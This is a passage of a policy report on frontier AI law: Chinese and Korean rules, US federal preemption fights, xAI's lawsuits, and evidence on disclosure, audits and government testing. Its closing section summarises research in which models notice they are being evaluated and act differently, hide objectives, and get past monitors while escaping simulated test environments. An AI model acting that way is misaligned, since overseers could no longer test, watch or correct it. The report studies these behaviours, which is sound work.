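- **Refusals:** the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer, which included questions about China's political system, history and culture.

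The limit on refusals stops a company from passing by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The chatbot has to discuss the political system acceptably.

The provider submits its results to the provincial internet regulator, which can test the service itself before passing the application to the national body. The law calls this filing, but it works much like licensing, because a company that launches a covered service without completing it may have to take the service down. Unlike the American state laws, the standard sets minimum scores.

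Those scores are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. A model could give approved answers about Chinese history and still be able to take over a computer network. The 2023 measures also exempt models not offered to the public in China, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without filing anything. A state or the federal government in the US could adopt a pre-release check, but the First Amendment would almost certainly rule out the political questions.

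China may be widening its approach. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These standards could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 measures leave out.

### South Korea: one law with a high threshold

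South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines support for the AI industry with rules meant to build public trust in AI products. The government wants the country to become one of the world's leading AI powers. It argues that companies will invest more readily if they know the rules and face few penalties while learning to follow them.

The act covers both powerful models and sensitive uses. Companies must tell people when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. "High-impact" uses, in fields such as health care, hiring, lending and energy, also require risk management and human oversight, among other duties. In the United States, a company would find similar rules on frontier models in California law and many of the rules on sensitive uses in Colorado law.

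The safety duties for powerful models apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree. They cover only systems that also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act does not require an outside evaluator.

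These extra conditions make the Korean rule narrower than California's definition of a frontier model, which depends on compute alone. They let the ministry leave out a large but harmless model. But they also make it harder for a developer to tell whether the rule applies, because it has to predict whether officials will consider its technology the most advanced as well as count operations.

The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry can't fine a company for failing to assess a powerful model's risks until it has investigated, ordered the company to correct the violation, and been disobeyed. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to limit investigations in that period to exceptional cases such as deaths or serious violations of rights. Even after that, $20,000 is trivial for a company that can afford to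 train a frontier model, so the threat of a public order from the ministry probably matters more.

### A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations

Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold and half of California's. It has never trained a larger one. It has signed the EU code and wants to offer the model as a public chatbot in all five places on 3 May 2027.

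| | Safety testing required before release | What the developer must submit | Who could stop the release on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | None | Nothing | Nobody |
| European Union | Full systemic-risk assessment, with external evaluators unless an exception applies | Notice that the model passes the threshold, a safety framework and a model report | The company must hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable; the AI Office can restrict or recall it |
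| Britain | None, though the AI Security Institute may ask for access | Nothing | Nobody under a frontier-specific law |
| China | Security assessment of training data and answers, including political content | Assessment results and an algorithm filing | The Cyberspace Administration, by not accepting the filing |
| South Korea | None under the rules for powerful models | Nothing under those rules, but the company must label AI output and, if it is large enough, appoint a local representative | Nobody under those rules |

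The company's EU compliance work would start months before the release. Suppose the company learns on 4 January 2027 that training will pass 10^25 operations. It has two weeks, until 18 January, to notify the Commission. It must approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying, by 15 February at the latest, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The model report is due by the release on 3 May. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

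The company might not launch in China, because a model trained mainly on foreign text could fail the political questions and the company might not want to retrain it to pass. A Chinese developer with an identical model would face the same assessment at home.

If the company later fine-tuned the model with slightly more than another 5 × 10^25 operations, the total would pass the compute thresholds in California and South Korea. SB 53 would then require a transparency report when the company released the new version, and a safety framework if the company's revenue exceeded $500 million. In Britain, the company would still have no legal duty to let anyone test the model.

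## Whether federal rules should override state laws

The European Union has one law on AI models for its 27 members. President Trump wants a single national rule for the United States too, but Congress has not passed one. Since December 2025, his administration has tried to hold back state laws without an act of Congress.

### Why one rule for the whole country

A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. Building a separate version for each state would be very expensive, so the strictest state's rule on how to develop a model tends to become the rule for everyone, including people in other states who have no vote in that state's elections. Trump made a similar case in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which he thought would be hardest on start-ups,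 and to states that regulate beyond their borders.

Frontier models also affect national security, and state officials usually can't see the classified information needed to judge some of the threats. If one state made a company publish too much about a weakness in its model, attackers could use the information anywhere. The worst accidents would also cross state lines, which is a good reason to protect everyone with the same law.

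The point about start-ups is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because most of the duties under those in California, New York and Illinois apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Why states want to keep their laws

Federal preemption can remove a state protection immediately, while the federal rule meant to replace it may take effect years later or never. An engineer at a frontier developer in California can now report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general and sue if the company retaliates. She could lose that protection if Congress froze state AI laws without passing its own.

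Federal protection can also disappear quickly. Biden's testing order lasted less than fifteen months. If Congress had decided in 2023 that the order was sufficient and barred states from regulating frontier AI, California could not have passed its own law after Trump revoked the order.

States can also test ideas that Congress may later copy. The main House bills borrowed heavily from California, and Illinois will show whether compliance audits are workable before the whole country has to pay for them.

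State officials from both parties have defended these powers. Forty attorneys general opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025, according to EPIC, although Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it. Many state officials would also welcome federal rules. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

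A person can consistently want one national rule and still oppose a freeze on state laws. The two sides mainly disagree about what should happen before Congress acts and how strong a federal law must be to fairly replace the state ones.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, partly because Senate rules restrict budget bills to spending and revenue.

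The grants came from the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. Cruz's version added $500 million, about 1.2 percent of that sum. Senator Maria Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, warned that this addition could bind every state in the programme, because federal officials could cancel grants they had already promised and reissue them with the new condition. Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the new money.

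On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise on a shorter freeze collapsed. Still, supporters had not found a version that could pass. SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) reports that they also failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill later that year.

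### What the December 2025 order has produced

Trump then told officials at the agencies he controls to look for ways to weaken or challenge the state laws he considered onerous. They had done only part of this by autumn 2026.

| Task in the order | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to sue over state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; the department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
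| Commerce Department: publish a list of onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed; still unpublished in late June |
| Commerce Department: make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Missed; in September officials said further guidance was not imminent |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in late June |
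| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed statement in July |
| White House: recommend a national law to Congress | No date | Published on 20 March 2026 |

The attorney general's memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's main legal grounds: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The department created a second task force in November 2026, but it coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and deals with the White House's SI Force (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

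Most of the other deadlines passed without results. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) observed that agencies had little time to write new policies that could survive in court. The Commerce Department's delay also held up the FCC, whose deadline is counted from the date the list is published.

The threat to withhold broadband money from states concerns roughly $21 billion left over after they pay to build networks. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that in March the agency running the programme postponed its guidance on which states might lose their share. In September the agency directed some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that more guidance on the leftover funds wasn't "coming right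 away", so the condition on AI laws apparently remained unsettled.

The order also lists topics that the White House's recommendation to Congress must leave to the states: child safety, most rules on data centres, and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions limit only the recommendation, so they don't prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

### Whether the pressure changed what states did

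States passed 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, 10 percent fewer than the 121 passed by the same date in 2025 (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, though ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

If the broadband threat was deterring legislators, states with more BEAD funding at stake should have been less likely to pass AI laws. The averages fit that prediction only if California is counted among the states without a new law. Counted that way, states without a new AI law had an average of $920.9 million in BEAD funding, and those with one had $742.2 million. Brennen expected California to pass an AI law later in the year, and moving it to the other group reverses the pattern, with averages of $779.6 million for states without a law and $873.7 million for states with one.

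The order may have had more influence on which subjects states chose. States passed 14 laws on companion chatbots, eight of them in states under full Republican control, and 28 on data centres. Both subjects were close to the order's exceptions. Legislators would probably have taken them up without the order, since parents and electricity customers were already complaining.

Axios reported that White House officials also contacted legislators in Republican states to seek changes to bills the officials disliked. These contacts may have had more effect than the order's formal measures, but outsiders can't easily count the bills that legislators dropped after a call.

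### The March 2026 framework

The White House sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026. The four-page document contains more than two dozen proposals on subjects including harm to children, data centres, scams and national security. Its main proposal on state power is that Congress should "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens".

That phrase leaves Congress to decide the hardest question, which is what counts as an undue burden. A trade group might see California's disclosure law as an undue burden, while Anthropic, which supported the law, might see it as a light one. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes the document as a direct sequel to the December order that goes further than earlier White House strategies by asking Congress for specific legislation.

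The administration hoped to advance a bill within a few months, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No such bill had become law by December. The House's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws on model development for three years. But its successor, the revised FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in force, as would the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft, according to Hashim and colleagues.

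Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, supports federal oversight but argued in June that the states "remain in the driver's seat". Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), he pointed out that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and that only Congress can preempt state laws broadly.

### How Congress can displace a state law

Congress can say in a statute which state laws it overrides. If it doesn't, a court may still find that a state law conflicts with the federal one, either because a company can't obey both or because the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. A court can also decide that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states can't regulate it too.

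*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) limits how Congress could impose a moratorium on state AI laws. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from legalizing sports betting. Congress may regulate private parties and displace state law in doing so, but it may not order state legislatures not to act. A statute that gave developers a federal right to train models free of state safety duties would probably pass this test, but one that only told legislatures to stop passing AI laws might not.

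Congress can also offer states money in return for giving up their laws, as Cruz proposed. The condition must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending, and it can't be coercive. An agency can impose only the conditions that Congress has authorized, so Trump's order tells the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". States could argue that Congress created the broadband programme to build internet connections and never mentioned AI safety.

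### What an agency can do without Congress

A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that it can't do so "unless and until Congress confers power upon it".

The proposed FCC disclosure standard would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act more directly than any other part of Trump's order, because it would regulate the same subject. But the limits of the FCC's authority are a serious problem for the proposal. Congress gave the commission authority over communications by wire and radio, and training a model in a data centre is neither. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to let the commission block all state net-neutrality laws after it had given up its own authority to regulate broadband in that way, despite its long-standing connection to the subject.

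The FTC has a different theory, based on its power to punish deception. In a proposed statement, it reasons that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal could be deceiving them, even if it is trying to comply with a state law. The FTC gives Colorado's AI act as its example and argues that federal law impliedly preempts such an act to the extent that the two conflict. The commission approved the proposal for comment by 2 votes to 0.

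A company can usually avoid the conflict by being honest about how it has adjusted its model. If a vendor changes a loan-scoring model to reduce a gap between men and women, and tells the banks that use it what it changed and why, the banks get what they were promised. The vendor has deceived nobody and can comply with both laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would accept a truthful disclosure, but might not accept one "buried in terms of service".

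The FTC could still argue that state laws obstruct federal policy by pushing developers to alter outputs in ways they can't fully explain. That claim is broader, and a policy statement doesn't require courts to accept it. EPIC (2026) told the FTC that the agency lacks authority to preempt state AI laws and had not shown how complying with such a law deceives anyone.

The theory would in any case have little effect on the frontier laws. SB 53 requires a company to report how it tested a model for biological weapons risks, but does not require it to change the model's answers about history or credit risk.

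### Interstate commerce after *National Pork Producers*

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, is the first ground the Justice Department's task force lists for challenging state AI laws.

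The Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws over their effects in other states in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all of California's pork comes from other states, so the law pushed farmers in places like Iowa to rebuild their barns. The producers argued that a state may not pass laws that in practice control business outside its borders. The Court rejected that general rule and let the law stand, which treated farmers in every state alike.

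SB 53 looks similar to the law upheld in *Ross*. It applies the same duties to developers in San Francisco and Austin, and many of the leading developers are Californian, so it would be hard to argue that it protects local companies from out-of-state competitors. The complaint that one state is governing the whole country has some political force, but after *Ross* it is seldom enough to win in court.

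After the Supreme Court's ruling in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), AI developers still have two arguments against state laws. Six of the nine justices preserved an older test, under which a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. A developer using that test would need evidence of the burden. The Court also distinguished California's rule on pork sales within the state from a law that directly controls transactions taking place wholly elsewhere. If California tried to fine a company that had trained and used a model only in Texas, the company would have a stronger case than the pork producers did.

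### Compelled disclosure and free speech

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all require companies to publish information, which may amount to forced speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make companies disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, provided the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

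Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California are more relevant to AI. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that the state probably could not make online services write reports on whether their products exposed children to harmful content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a law requiring social media companies to describe how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In both cases, the state was asking companies for opinions on contested subjects.

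A developer challenging SB 53 would argue that a safety framework does the same. The law makes a company explain publicly how it assesses the risk that a model might evade its developer's control, and whether that could happen is disputed. The law is easier to defend where it requires facts, such as whether an outside evaluator took part or what a test found.

California could reply that the earlier laws were about the content people see online, while SB 53 is about deaths, injuries and property damage. States have long required safety information about dangerous products. SB 53 also lets a company redact its documents and describe its own approach in its own words. These differences are substantial, but no court has decided whether they are enough to distinguish SB 53 from the earlier laws. The incident-reporting requirement is probably the least open to legal challenge, because the reports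 go confidentially to the state and mainly describe events. The requirement to publish a framework is more open to challenge, because much of a framework is judgement.

Trump's order tells the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

The first federal intervention against a state AI law concerned algorithmic discrimination rather than frontier models. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, claiming that it violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first such intervention, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

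The Justice Department (2026) made two equal-protection arguments against Colorado's act. The first was that the act required companies to prevent unintended differences in results between groups. The vendor of the hiring tool in the earlier example, which recommended 20 percent of men and 12 percent of women, might close the gap by setting a lower bar for women, and would then be treating applicants differently by sex. The second was that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

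The second argument looks stronger than the first. The vendor could also close the gap by removing a criterion unrelated to the job, and federal employment law has long penalized unjustified differences in results. If a duty to avoid such differences were unconstitutional in itself, part of federal civil-rights law would be open to the same challenge. An exemption that favours some groups is harder to defend, especially since the Supreme Court restricted race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

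No judge has ruled on either argument. On the day the federal government intervened, all three parties asked the court to suspend the case because Colorado's legislature was considering a replacement law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. His order protects companies from penalties for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides whether to block the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains.

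The Washington Legal Foundation article counts this as the task force's first win. The win was modest because Weiser had consented to the pause. The joint motion, quoted by StateScoop, stated that he did not intend to enforce the act or any replacement until he had finished writing the rules for it.

Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It removed the duty of care at the centre of the suit, which EPIC thinks may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. But the pause also covers the new act, according to LawFuel. The suit was still pending when *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that a hearing on the rules was planned for 26 October.

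Colorado's new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement could start later. Once the state adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction, according to the National Law Review. If the state adopted them on 15 December 2026, xAI would have until 12 January 2027 to file. If the court then ruled on 12 March, companies would be safe from penalties for anything they did up to 26 March, even if xAI lost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) also warns that the suit could delay the effective date.

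Even a victory for xAI would have little bearing on SB 53, because the federal government's argument in Colorado concerns equal treatment of people, while frontier laws like SB 53 concern disasters. The case would not settle whether states may regulate how companies develop AI.

### Minnesota and the frontier laws

xAI brought another suit on 27 July 2026, against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company in August, Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported.

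xAI argued that the law was so broad that it restricted protected speech. The judge refused to block it on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day. A company that wants to stop a state law before it starts would be wise to sue early.

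No one is known to have sued to strike down SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, even though SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law, which rules out two of the most likely challengers. A company might also prefer to wait until a state tries to penalize it before suing, especially in New York and Illinois, where the main requirements haven't taken effect.

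The Justice Department could sue on its own, but Jung expects that to be harder than joining a private suit, as the department did in Colorado. The department would need to show its own legal basis for a case, and it would be challenging a disclosure duty that some of the regulated companies say they can accept.

### Counting laws and comparing them

Supporters of preemption often point to the number of state AI laws. Brennen counted 159 in 2025, while the tracking firm MultiState counted 145, according to S&P Global. The totals differ because there is no agreed definition of an AI law. Counting bills gives an even higher figure, but most bills never pass. In the first half of 2026, legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14.

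These figures show that state legislatures are busy, but they are a poor measure of the burden on a frontier developer, because a law on health insurers' use of AI or on fake intimate images doesn't require another safety test of the developer's model. In 2025 only California and New York passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois followed in 2026, and Connecticut adopted only the protection for whistleblowers.

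Because the three main laws share their thresholds and nearly all their definitions, a company can mostly comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each rule:

- **Framework:** write one document with the detail that New York asks for, and publish it for all three states.
- **Incidents:** report within 72 hours, which also meets California's 15-day limit, and send the report to three agencies.
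- **Audit:** hire one auditor each year for Illinois.
- **Ownership:** file separate statements in New York and Illinois, and pay both states' fees.

None of these duties prevents a company from performing another, and the current laws are closer to one set of rules with state additions than to three different sets. That could change, since New York's new office can write additional rules and the Massachusetts proposal would add an outside evaluation every 120 days.

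### The cost of differences

If Congress overrides state laws but keeps the same duties, companies save money only where they would otherwise have to repeat or change their work for another state. If an annual audit costs $1 million under state law, a company would still pay $1 million for the same audit under federal law. Some opponents of state laws also want fewer duties, but that is an argument about how strict the rules should be, and it would apply to a single national law as well.

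A simple calculation shows why similarity matters more than the number of states. Suppose one frontier law costs a company $5 million a year, and each additional matching law adds 10 percent of that for extra filings and legal advice. If each additional law instead required the work to start again, it would add the full $5 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the results would be:

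| | Matching laws | Completely different laws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 states | $6 million (1.2% of revenue) | $15 million (3%) |
| 50 states | $29.5 million (5.9%) | $250 million (50%) |

The amounts are invented, but the comparison explains how both sides can sound right. People worried about fifty unrelated laws are describing the case at the bottom right of the table, while people defending today's frontier laws are describing the one at the top left.

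There is no established estimate of how much more it costs to have three frontier laws instead of one. The best-known estimate of what a patchwork of state laws costs comes from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, projected that privacy laws in all 50 states could cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year. That figure can't be applied to the frontier laws, because it covers the many ordinary businesses that hold personal data, while the frontier laws come from only three states and place their main duties on perhaps a dozen companies.

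OpenAI's conduct provides some indirect evidence that compliance costs come mainly from differences between state laws. The company supported the Illinois law as part of its "reverse federalism", the plan to build a national standard out of matching state laws. It probably would not have done so if complying with a third state's law were ruinously expensive. Yet it objected to the outside evaluations proposed in Massachusetts and warned of fragmented oversight, though it may simply dislike having outsiders judge its models. A start-up just above the revenue threshold might find even matching laws more expensive than OpenAI does, because it has fewer lawyers and less of the paperwork already in place.

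Companies could settle much of this by publishing their compliance costs in a form outsiders can check. They would need to separate the work required by any one law from the extra work for the second and third states, and record any release they delayed or changed because the states' rules differed. If the extra work came to a few percent of what developers spend on safety, the burden would be small. If it took staff away from testing, led smaller companies to stay below the threshold deliberately, or forced a developer to break one state's law to obey another's, the case for preemption would be much stronger. The first full year of such figures would be 2028, when the main duties of all three laws will be in force.

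## Whether disclosure, audits and government tests make models safer

Nobody has yet measured whether disclosure, audits or government tests reduce accidents with frontier models, so it is hard to judge whether rules requiring them are worth their cost. SB 53 is eleven months old, the Illinois audits have not begun, and catastrophes are too rare for statistics to show an effect. The available evidence is about earlier steps, such as whether companies keep their published promises, whether auditors report what they see, and whether developers fix the faults testers find.

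### What companies have published under SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply. Other developers rely on their existing frameworks, which they continue to revise.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the published frameworks of twelve developers and followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it.

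Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies' accounts clearly identified 140 (36 percent), mentioned only the general subject of 134 and omitted 118. Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

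For example, Google DeepMind set one threshold at a model that substantially accelerated AI research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate of progress. A later version of the threshold dropped the number, though the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

SB 53 does not seem to have made revisions easier to follow. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 percent of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had. But the law requires a company to give its reasons, not list its changes, so a general explanation may be enough to comply. xAI made 44 material changes in a revision between December 2025 and June 2026 and published no account of it. California's attorney general would have grounds to ask the company for its reasons.

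Zhu was the only human to classify the changes. Claude models did the first pass and the later checks, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, though using their answers changed the overall rates by only a few points. The study measures what companies promise rather than how they test, and a company with a weaker framework may still test its models well.

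The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed but urged the company to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored California's law against ten principles and found only "partial or vague alignment", mainly because the law requires companies to disclose their plans but not to demonstrate that those plans work.

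Disclosure laws can reduce harm in other fields. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states that adopted these laws at different times and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. The effect could be measured because identity theft is common and some states had no such law for years. Researchers can't easily repeat the method for frontier AI, because catastrophes are rare and California's law affects how companies develop models for the whole country.

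### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that the company did not appear to have them.

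OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its tests suggested the model could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, thought the wording was clear.

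The case partly supports disclosure. Outsiders could compare the framework with the release because both were public, and OpenAI had to defend its decision. But outsiders couldn't settle the argument, because OpenAI held much of the evidence and had written the standard itself. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

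Even less is known about incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential portal where developers and the public can report them, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office has published no count, and its first annual summary is not due until 2027. The reports may contain little, since the law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

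### What other audits show about independence

The duty to hire an auditor in Illinois starts in January 2028, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

The most relevant experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to check some of the readings.

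Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. Audits can therefore make an industry safer, but the result is evidence against the Illinois design, in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor and nobody rechecks the work. The pooled funding and public ratings proposed in Massachusetts are closer to the new system.

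The comparison is limited because a second team can check a reading of a chimney's emissions by measuring them again, while compliance with a safety framework is partly a matter of judgement.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 factory audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, when the same person had audited it before, and when the team had less training. Auditors were not assigned at random, so some of these factories may really have been better run. Still, Illinois could have all three conditions if only a few firms can audit a frontier developer.

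Auditors also miss much of what people deliberately hide. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a study of 1,921 workplace fraud cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that tips exposed 43 percent of the cases and external audits exposed 3 percent. More than half of the tips came from employees. These figures understate the value of audits, which may deter some fraud and are not mainly meant to find it. But they suggest that California's whistleblower protections could expose more concealed breaches than an annual audit would.

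In New York City, companies decide whether an AI audit law applies to them, which makes compliance hard to check. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish the results of an independent bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other employers may have broken the law or decided that their software fell outside it, and outsiders can't tell which. Illinois leaves companies less discretion because its thresholds are numerical, though developers still calculate whether they meet them.

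An auditor who examines the model itself needs deep access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, but it supports giving evaluators more access than an ordinary customer has.

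### Faults that government testers found

Government testing has produced the clearest cases of an outsider finding a fault and a developer fixing it, such as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some reports led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in enforcement or further training of the filters that detect dangerous requests.

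These products were safer after the tests than before, but nobody has published how many of the reported faults developers did not fix. The institute's finding that a newer model took forty times longer to jailbreak is more systematic evidence. It shows that safeguards improved, but not how much of the improvement came from government testing.

Tests are better at showing that a model has a fault than at showing that it has none, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested.

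*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that such awareness changes behaviour. A model took fewer covert actions against its instructions when researchers increased its awareness of being tested, and more when they reduced it.

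The problem has grown since. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

Testers can partly compensate by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this is also becoming less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra was likewise better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

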